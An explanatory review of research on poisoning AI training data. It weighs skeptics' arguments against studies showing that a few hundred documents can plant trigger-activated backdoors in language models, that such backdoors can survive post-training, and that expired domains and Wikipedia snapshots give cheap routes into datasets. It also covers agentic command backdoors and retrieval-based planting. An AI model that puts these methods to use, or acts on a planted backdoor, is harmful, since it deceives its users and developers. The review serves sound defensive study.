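# Skeptics of practical data poisoning: the case that ordinary training, realistic attackers and data curation limit the threat

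## How web data could be poisoned, and what the skeptics dispute

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Researchers demonstrated it on simple classifiers more than a decade ago. It drew wider attention once companies began to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on text from the open web, where anyone can publish a page. In laboratory experiments, a small amount of planted text has changed what a model does. Skeptics doubt that an outsider could repeat those experiments on a leading company's model, because the company chooses the training data, the training method and the filters.

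### How a model learns from web text

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage. The model receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's numerical settings to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and the habits of the people who wrote the text.

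A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers turn it into a better one through post-training. They first train it on example conversations (instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning), then apply methods that favor answers people or other models rate more highly.

Most pretraining text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the corpus behind a family of open models, and 100% of those in two other open corpora. Nobody reads all this text. A trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words, which would take one person more than 5,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. Instead, a software curation pipeline extracts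 the main text from each page, checks its language, drops documents that look low-quality and removes near-copies.

There is far less post-training data than pretraining data, and companies often check it by hand, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. An attacker who could reach that data could mount a more potent attack, but an outsider who can only publish web pages cannot reach it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) makes the same distinction between attacks open to any participant in the web and attacks that need access to a later stage. The dispute over outsiders is therefore mostly about pretraining.

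### The chain an outside attacker must complete

To profit from poisoned web text, an outsider needs six things to happen in order:

1. The attacker places text on the web, on a site of their own or on someone else's.
2. A crawler fetches the page, and the extraction software keeps the attacker's part of it.
3. The curation pipeline lets the document through.
4. The model learns the intended behavior from it, in the midst of a vast amount of clean text.
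5. The behavior outlasts post-training.
6. The attacker gets something out of the deployed model that was worth the trouble.

The early links lend themselves to arithmetic. Graf and colleagues, who study comments posted on other people's web pages, write the chance that a planted text enters the training corpus as a product:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(crawl captures it, given that the page accepted it) × P(filters keep it, given that the crawl captured it)

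An attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the corpus must try about *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is that product. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a hundred documents take about 100,000 attempts. Software can post comments in bulk, so low odds on each page do not rule out an attack. But the attacker controls none of the three terms directly. Site owners decide who may post, crawler operators decide what to fetch, and model developers decide what to keep.

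Much of the research assumes that the attacker already controls some of the training data, an amount called the poison budget, and examines what the attacker could do with it. Zhang and colleagues mostly assume a budget of 0.1%, or a billion tokens for every trillion in the corpus. In other respects their attacker is weak, since it does not know the model's design and cannot control when the model sees the poison or how post-training is done. Security researchers call a description of an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy a threat model. The setting is black-box if the attacker does not know the model under attack and white-box if the attacker does.

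The AI company Anthropic, writing about a poisoning study it ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also said that an attacker's main difficulty is less the number of poisoned examples than getting any data they control into the training set. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poisoned text by making the page longer.

### What the attacker might want

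The attacker's goal determines how hard the later links are. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. Zhang and colleagues tested one backdoor that made the model output nonsense (a denial-of-service backdoor), one that made it repeat the private instructions it had been given, and one that was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. Backdoors appeal to attackers because they are easy to conceal. Without the trigger, the model with the denial-of-service backdoor produced no more gibberish than a clean one, so ordinary testing would probably miss it. However, someone has to get the trigger into the deployed model's input.

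Belief manipulation needs no trigger. The attacker wants the model to favor a chosen claim, product or side whenever a user raises the subject. Zhang and colleagues gave examples such as a preference for HP printers over Epson ones, or the false belief that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Such poison could affect everyone who asks about the subject, which makes it useful to an advertiser or a propagandist, but also lets anyone who checks see the altered behavior.

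A third kind of attacker wants to lower the model's overall performance. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this older aim with backdoors, which leave normal accuracy intact. Some opponents of generative AI have now adopted it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, describe a service called Poison Fountain that gives crawlers text and code that read normally but are wrong. People who run such tools may see the sabotage itself as the reward, so the last link is easier for them than for a criminal looking for income.

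All three goals work through training, but a chatbot can repeat a planted claim even if nobody has poisoned its training. Many chatbots search the web while they compose an answer and copy the pages they find into their input. Someone who plants a misleading page where the search will find it can change the answer that same day without changing the model. The effect ends when the page is removed or pushed down the search results, whereas poison in training data stays in the model until developers train it out or replace the model. If the planted page contains instructions addressed to the chatbot, security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, lists it separately from poisoning, as the OECD's summary shows.

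The two methods can also work together. Zhang and colleagues imagine a publisher who has planted a denial-of-service backdoor during pretraining and then puts the trigger on its own web pages, so that a chatbot retrieving its copyrighted articles produces gibberish. Every step of the training attack would still have to succeed before retrieving the trigger could have this effect.

### The claim that sharpened the dispute

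For years, researchers mostly assumed that attackers could get their content into training data. In slides for a talk, Carlini (2023), a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, observed that there had been almost no "real" attacks on machine learning despite about 6,000 papers on the subject. He blamed a habit of studying what an attack could do without asking whether anyone could carry it out. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the talk, describes two ways an attacker with little money and no inside knowledge could place chosen content in datasets that people were actually using.

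The first attack, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning, exploits the way researchers share very large image collections. Copyright, privacy and storage costs discourage them from distributing the images, so they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the ones the dataset's makers saw. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could spend less than $60 a year to control at least 0.01% of each dataset they examined. For LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million captioned images, that means about 40,000 images. The figure for COYO-700M was similar, and on the day that dataset was released, domains available for under $1,000 already hosted 0.1% of its images.

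The researchers bought several such domains for each of ten datasets and logged requests for images. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they returned error messages instead. To test the effect of poisoning, they trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some of the images. With 1,000 replaced images for each target, 60% of attempts to make the model mislabel a particular picture succeeded, as did over 90% of attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene.

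Their other method, frontrunning, targets text. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot after the live page is corrected. Because the snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker would need to make the edit before then, but late enough that no editor reverted it first. From these timings and 18 months of records on how fast editors reverse changes, the researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits to test this. They called the estimate conservative, but conceded that limits on editing speed and bans on offending accounts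 would probably keep a real attacker below it.

To counter split-view poisoning, the researchers proposed publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, so that the user's software can discard any file that has changed. Six of the datasets adopted this. However, harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash. Of the 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals. To counter frontrunning, Wikipedia could visit articles in random order, or hold back each snapshot while trusted editors clean it. The researchers estimate that giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

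Reviewers accepted the paper for a leading security conference in 2024, but complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing and so reveals no new weakness. The authors answered that practically every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, including three released after they first posted their findings. Their case is stronger on the practical question, because a known remedy doesn't protect people who don't use it. Joint guidance led by the US National Security Agency, *AI Data Security* (2025), covers both techniques, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*. In a 2025 presentation, Apostol Vassilev of NIST also called large-scale poisoning "feasible".

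It is less clear how much this matters for a frontier language model. The expired-domain attack depends on lists of links, whereas Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a later buyer of a domain cannot alter what the archive already holds. Wikipedia is used to train language models, but Graf and colleagues count it as only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Developers often give it extra weight in training, however, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out. The defenses also do not carry over to Common Crawl, which Carlini and colleagues acknowledge has no trusted original to compare against and no editor to catch bad changes. They also checked two datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack, and found no malicious case, only a domain reseller serving advertisements.

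### Where the skeptics attack the chain

Few skeptics deny that strangers can put text on the web. They dispute later steps in a poisoning attack, though they don't all dispute the same ones.

The longest-standing doubt is whether models learn what an attacker plants in their training data, and whether they retain it. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) that published attacks on image classifiers often failed once the training followed common practice. The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic and its partners, who used 250 documents to plant a denial-of-service backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. That result addresses the fourth link, learning, but leaves the fifth, survival through post-training, largely open.

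A second group of skeptics asks what an attacker would gain from poisoning. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers weigh costs against benefits and tend to choose simple tactics. On this view, poisoning could work and still be rare, because someone who wants to spread a claim or get past a safeguard has cheaper ways to do it.

The remaining objection is about curation, the third link. In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini called web datasets "necessarily uncurated" because of their size. That is fair if curation means checking each item by hand, but developers of language models pass crawled text through automatic filters that discard much of it. As Graf and colleagues point out, neither Carlini and colleagues nor Zhang, Rando and colleagues tracked their poison through those filters, so their results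 don't show how much of it would have reached a model.

These skeptics question how dangerous the published attacks are in practice, but they do not claim that poisoning cannot happen. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many published methods "do not pose a practical threat", but in the same sentence called some of the newer ones "cause for practitioner concern". Apruzzese and colleagues grant that nobody can rule out powerful adversaries turning to machine-learning models in the future.

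## Do the attacks still work under ordinary training?

A poisoning attack can succeed in a paper and fail elsewhere, because the researchers who designed it also chose the network, the training settings and often the picture to attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category such as "frog" or "airplane". They rebuilt four published attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changed the conditions one at a time, and most of the attacks proved fragile. These results are the skeptics' best evidence on training, but they apply only partly to language models, where poison can be plain text.

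### How a poisoned image works

The attacks build on an idea called feature collision. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer uses them to pick a category. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake a particular airplane photo for a frog. The attacker alters the pixels of ordinary frog photos so that they still look like frogs to a person but have almost the same features as the airplane photo. Anyone checking the dataset sees frogs labeled as frogs. After training on them, the final layer labels images with similar features as frogs, including the unaltered airplane photo.

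To make each poison, the attacker searches for the image *x* that minimizes

‖f(*x*) − f(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

where *t* is the target (the airplane), *b* is the base image (a frog) and f is the part of the network that computes features. The first term is small when the poison's features match the target's. The second is small when the poison still looks like the base image, and β sets how much that matters.

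The method's weakness is that the attacker has to know f. Two networks trained on the same pictures usually compute different features, so pixel changes that move a frog next to the airplane in one network may leave it among the frogs in another. If the developer trains a network from scratch, its features don't exist yet when the attacker makes the poison.

The other three attacks are variations on this idea. Convex polytope surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons instead of matching each poison's features to the target's. The hidden-trigger backdoor matches the poisons' features to those of pictures that carry a small patch, so that the patch later causes the error. The clean-label backdoor distorts pictures to make their normal content harder to learn from, then adds a patch for the network to rely on instead.

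### What happened under standard conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They chose the target and base pictures at random for each trial, because success depended heavily on which pictures were used and earlier papers had often tested a single pair of categories. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each attack succeeded.

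| Attack | Original settings | Standard training | Smaller pixel changes | Separate pretraining data | Unfamiliar network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 51 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 12 | 80 | 100 | 16 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 86 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 11 | 59 | 25 | 2 |

Standard training means stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimizer for image networks, plus data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the pictures during training. The designers of feature collision and convex polytope had used a different optimizer, Adam, and no augmentation. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept Adam and added augmentation, feature collision already fell to 42%, so the change of optimizer did not cause its decline. For convex polytope the optimizer mattered as well, with 37% under Adam and 12% under gradient descent. (The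 paper's main text gives 19.09% instead of 12%, but 100 trials cannot produce that figure, and the appendix has 12%.)

Not every change hurt every attack. Convex polytope did better when the network was pretrained on a separate collection of pictures. The clean-label backdoor kept its 86% success rate against an unfamiliar network only because its original test already used one. But an attacker cannot count on the developer making only one choice that weakens the attack. Even flipping the target picture left to right cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, so the attack would probably struggle to hide a real car from a camera that sees it at changing angles.

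The researchers then combined these conditions in a benchmark and added two newer attacks. When they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, each of the four older attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Of the newer attacks, Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 32% on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset. Bullseye Polytope succeeded only 2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 44% on TinyImageNet.

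Knowing the network still helped a great deal. The Witches' Brew poisons, made with a network type called ResNet-18, worked in 45% of trials against freshly trained networks of that type and in 8% against another type, VGG11. An attacker who doesn't know the network can partly compensate by designing poisons against several at once (an ensemble). With 250 poisons, this raised feature collision's success in black-box tests from 17% to 69%, and convex polytope's from 5% to 37%. But 250 poisons were a tenth of that training set, as many pictures as in a whole category. With 50 poisons, the feature-collision ensemble succeeded about 20% of the time.

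These results support the skeptics' view of the older attacks, particularly when a developer trains from scratch with a network the attacker has never seen. They give less support to the general claim that poisoning fails, because the newest attacks did best. Schwarzschild and colleagues called further advances "inevitable".

### Share or count

Most papers stated the poison budget as a percentage of the training data, and the same experiments showed a problem with this. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoned share at 1% while they enlarged the training set from 500 pictures to 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Attacks tested at the same percentage are therefore not comparable if their datasets differ in size.

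To estimate how many pictures one attacker could realistically supply, they also searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied between 5 pictures (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"). Even an attacker who poisoned 10% of one category would control only 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 equal categories, far less than the published attacks assumed.

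That was more reassuring in 2020 than it is now, since Carlini and colleagues later estimated that poisoning the same share of a large image dataset, tens of thousands of pictures, would cost under $60 a year. Whether that is a small or large amount of poison depends on whether an attack's success is determined by the fraction of the data that is poisoned or by the number of poisoned images.

### Poison written in plain text

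Attackers who poison text avoid most of the difficulties above. A poisoned image has to look correctly labeled while teaching the network something else, but pretraining text has no labels, and the model learns to continue whatever text it is trained on. An attacker who wants a model to produce gibberish after a trigger can write documents in which gibberish follows the trigger. This takes no knowledge of the network and doesn't depend on delicate pixel patterns that augmentation could disrupt. The failures on CIFAR-10 are therefore poor evidence that poisoning will fail on language models. It still matters whether an experiment uses realistic amounts of clean data and follows the model through all of its training.

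Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how the amount of training data affects poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the 250-document study by Anthropic and its partners. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. To plant a denial-of-service backdoor, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

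The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed on all of them.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model should have needed about 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

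The pattern held in two further experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a finished assistant, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

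A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict what the model learned from the poison. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. However, the German-switching behavior in the 6.9-billion-parameter model slowly weakened once the researchers stopped adding poison and continued training on clean text.

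This is strong evidence against the idea that larger datasets automatically protect larger models, but it covers only a simple, low-stakes behavior in models much smaller than today's leading ones. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold at larger scale or for more harmful behaviors, which had proved harder to plant in earlier work. It also called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

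### Why 250 is not a universal number

Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies with the behavior and with the examples. In 161 fine-tuning runs reported in *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that success tracked the number of poisoned examples and not their share, but no attack succeeded with fewer than 750. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that success on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ranged from 3% to 80% when the number of poisoned examples stayed fixed and only the selection changed. Studies that choose their poisoned examples at random may therefore underestimate a careful attacker.

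Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples which fail to create a backdoor alone can create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. With only poisoned examples, the model has no evidence of whether the odd behavior belongs to the trigger or to the task as a whole, and the clean examples provide that evidence. All three findings come from fine-tuning, though, not from the pretraining that an outsider could reach.

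The share does matter to someone who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models then predicted clean text. If ε is the corrupted share and Δ the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, their results roughly follow

Δ ≈ C ε^*a*

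where C and *a* are constants fitted to the data. Standard smooth models of learning imply that *a* is 2. Training brings a model to the bottom of a valley in its error, where a small push barely raises the error at all, so a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and length of training.

Halder and colleagues reproduce such exponents in a simplified model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A number *q* describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the data grow in proportion to the model, and 2 − 2/*q* when data are far more plentiful. If *q* is 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poisoned share tenfold reduces the damage about 4-fold or 21-fold. Dilution still protects the model, but less than the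 100-fold reduction the smooth theory predicts. Applying the simplified model to real language models requires an assumption about how they train, and the experiments used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do. The experiments provide no evidence that a few hundred documents could noticeably lower a large model's overall quality.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100 examples) were harmful. On average, larger models more readily learned to answer harmful requests and to express a political bias. They also tended to learn a backdoor that inserted flaws into code more readily, but that trend was not statistically significant. In one model family, Gemma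 2, larger models were less susceptible.

The researchers fine-tuned finished models, and they acknowledge that poison planted on the web might make up a share of the training data orders of magnitude below the lowest rate they tested. The study is therefore little help in estimating how much poison an outsider would need in pretraining, but it weakens the argument that size alone will protect frontier models.

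### What survives post-training

Souly and colleagues tested their pretraining backdoors before any post-training. A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had tested whether poisoning persisted through post-training. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then applied instruction tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

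Three of the four attacks still worked. When the trigger was present, the denial-of-service models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. The prompt-stealing backdoor leaked more text than a hand-written attack at every model size except the smallest, and belief manipulation consistently shifted the models' preferences.

The backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers failed because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, not because post-training removed it. The models had seen only about 5% of the data in a full training run, so a more capable model might be able to give such answers.

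The denial-of-service backdoor also survived when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, but it had no clear effect at 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the threshold was between roughly 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents). The comparison is rough because the two studies used different poisoned texts, but it suggests that a gibberish backdoor doesn't need vastly more poisoned tokens to survive post-training.

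Other backdoors are less durable. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted during instruction tuning, that made models comply with harmful requests until clean DPO deactivated it. The DPO data came from a collection about harmless behavior, so it probably trained the models directly against what the backdoor had taught. Zhang and colleagues used data from the same collection, but their backdoor made models print gibberish, which has little to do with the data's examples of polite refusals.

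The most demanding test so far is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). The researchers tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data could make an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands) run a harmful command on the user's computer. After pretraining, the models went through instruction tuning, DPO and further training on command-line tasks. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of test prompts. Each result comes from a single training run.

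The attack did work at a much larger dose, when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poison. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of prompts, compared with 52% for the middle model and 13% for the smallest. On a single attempt, the largest model's rate was 51%. With the less effective trigger, its rate was only about 10% even over 32 attempts.

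The number of poisoned documents also predicted success less reliably than it had for gibberish. With the less effective trigger, 50,000 documents produced success rates of 0.6%, 21% and 0.8% in the small, middle and large models, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. Single runs vary too much to show whether the poisoned share of the training data matters here, but these results don't show that a fixed number of documents has a constant effect.

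For the largest model, 0.1% of the data was roughly half a million documents, 2,000 times the number that was enough to produce gibberish. With the more effective trigger, the researchers tested no amounts between 2,500 documents and half a million, so the number an attacker would need could be anywhere in that range.

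## Would a real attacker choose to poison training data?

Even if poisoning would work on a frontier model, outsiders may have little reason to try it. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include security staff at Meta and Norton as well as academics, argue that attackers prefer simple tactics. Their evidence comes from attacks on finished models, so applying it to poisoning is an inference. The inference is reasonable, but it is a much stronger argument against elaborate poisoning than against crude poisoning.

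### How attackers fool finished models

The title of their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, refers to a standard research technique. A gradient measures how much a model's output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. An attacker with a copy of a phishing detector can use the gradient to find small changes to a fake bank page that make the detector classify the page as genuine. Without a copy, the attacker can estimate the gradient by sending the detector many slightly different pages and comparing the scores.

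Facebook's defenses against spam show why poisoning training data may be of little use outside the laboratory. The first three layers look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and behavior unlike that of ordinary users, such as posting very fast. The fourth is a model that judges the content of the post, and most research papers attack this layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may lead to a ban one time and a CAPTCHA the next. Because a single spam post earns almost nothing, spammers also have to post in bulk, which exposes them to the earlier layers.

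To see what attackers do, the researchers examined results from a commercial detector that checks screenshots of web pages for imitations of well-known brands. The detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages in July 2022. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), then studied those closely. They found simple tricks of a kind phishers have used for decades, such as company names in an unusual style (25 pages), blurred logos (23) and cropped images (20).

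This sample would miss any page that fooled the detector completely, because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about. The researchers also concede that they can't be sure how any page was made, since educated guessing and gradient calculations can produce similar results.

The remaining case study is a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page, and the organizers ranked those teams by how many queries they had sent to the detectors.

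| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the resources an attack needs, and the winners used the fewest. But the winners were two specialists from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last day, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished in 12 days. The fourth team probably automated its search, which takes many queries but little human effort. Nobody recorded the hours each team worked, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that an attack with few queries can still take a lot of time and expertise.

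Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 27% of the papers did not mention cost, and only 20% included experiments on systems in real use. They recommend that threat models cover the whole system, including the parts that collect training data, and estimate the costs to attacker and defender.

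### Applying the cost argument to poisoning

All three case studies concern evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input to a finished model. Poisoning comes up mainly in a remark about goals: a real attacker doesn't want a poisoned dataset for its own sake, but may use one to get past a defense. Such an attacker would compare poisoning with other methods. If a method succeeds with probability *p*, brings a benefit *B* and costs *C*, its expected gain is

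*pB* − *C*

and a rational attacker picks the method with the largest gain. Poisoning could therefore be cheap and profitable and still lose to something better.

An attacker who poisons web text also learns very little from failure. The contestants could see a score after every query, but for each attempt a poisoner has to wait for a crawler to fetch the page and for a company to train and release a model. If the model then behaves normally, the attacker can't tell whether the crawler missed the page, a filter removed it or later training erased its effect.

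The benefit is uncertain too. The company may replace the model before the attacker can exploit it, and a backdoor works only when its trigger appears in the model's input. Someone who wants a chatbot to break its rules can instead try different prompts and see each answer immediately, and someone who wants it to repeat a claim can publish a page for its search tool to find.

Attackers can reduce some of this uncertainty by testing the attack on a small model of their own. Such a test is more informative given the finding that about 250 documents planted a backdoor that made models of very different sizes output gibberish. The test still would not reveal a company's private filters or post-training.

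Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make a related case from the defender's side. They define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by the cost of its consequences, and ask when a company should pay for a robust model, which is hard to manipulate but usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If a normal model has accuracy *A*, attacks make up a share *q* of its inputs and all errors cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than *A* × *q*. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs being attacks, the company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, and less once it counts the extra cost of training.

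Raff and colleagues put the probability of a poisoning attack near zero and call poisoning by outsiders without full knowledge of the model "unrealistic". That rating rests on their own judgment, and their formula suits evasion better, because each evasion attempt causes at most one error, while a single successful poisoning can affect many answers. They also say that an attacker's efforts are probably better spent elsewhere if the attack requires changing a lot of data, but the attack in the gibberish experiments did not require this.

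They recommend ordinary security measures instead, such as restoring an older copy of the data or cryptographically signing each item and its label. A signature reveals later tampering, but it can't show that a web page already contained poison when the developer collected it.

### What attackers can reach and what companies fear

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data. Researchers had often assumed that attackers had far more access. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three even more.

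This is a fair criticism of the older papers, but a company can keep its dataset private and still fill it with text from the web. Among respondents whose data was closed to outsiders, 47% used no public data, but about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources. Nearly half of all respondents adapted models that others had trained, so they could inherit poison without collecting poisoned data themselves. Developers of large language models depend on public text far more than most companies in the survey do. The criticism also doesn't apply to the newer pretraining experiments, in which poison made up a tiny fraction of the data.

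Companies have worried about poisoning for years without doing much about it. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and asked which attack on their machine-learning systems would hurt them most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes, ahead of model theft with 6. But only 3 of the 25 that answered a question about security said they protected these systems, and only 6 of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the main threats were still targeted phishing emails and malware.

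Only 5 of the 28 organizations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so many knew too little to judge whether other threats mattered more. That makes it harder for skeptics to read their inaction as a sensible judgment. The organizations' fear of poisoning also doesn't show that it was common. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that the fear may have come from the publicity around Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, Twitter users taught it to post racist messages.

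### Why the argument allows for crude poisoning

The people who corrupted Tay typed offensive messages and watched the results, without computing gradients. Phishers work similarly when they blur a logo and see whether the page gets through. If real attackers prefer simple methods, they should avoid the carefully optimized images in the older poisoning papers, but they have less reason to avoid planting ordinary text, which can cost very little.

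Raff and colleagues looked for real examples of outsiders poisoning a model they knew little about, and found none. But they excluded attacks carried out by hand, giving Tay as an example, and the cost argument makes that kind of poisoning the most likely. Grosse and colleagues mention that an earlier survey reported cases of poisoning in practice.

The Tay case also supports the skeptics in one respect. Tay learned from its users as they talked to it, so they quickly saw whether their efforts were working. Someone who poisons pretraining data doesn't get that quick feedback.

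A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues end their paper by conceding that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet". Backdoors would be even harder to count because they stay hidden until triggered. Even if someone noticed a planted belief, an investigator would have to show that it came from poisoned training data.

The cost argument also works best for attackers who want money. Apruzzese and colleagues say that most, but not all, spammers are economically rational. Activists who run poisoning services may not need a profit, and a government may pay for propaganda for years without knowing whether it works. In the formula above, such attackers have a larger *B* or care less about *C*. But even governments have limited budgets, as the researchers point out, so they too have reason to prefer whatever works fastest.

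### Did the reported cases affect training or retrieval?

In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a contest he had invented. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The chatbots almost certainly found the page through web search, because a day is far too short for a company to pretrain and release a new model. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) nevertheless presented the episode as training-data poisoning.

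Germain also had the quick feedback that a poisoner lacks. When some chatbots' answers described the page as a possible joke, he added a statement that it was not satire, and for a while the answers seemed to treat it more seriously. The trick doesn't always work. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said another reporter had tried to take his title with her own page and failed, probably because more pages mentioned his claim, including his BBC article.

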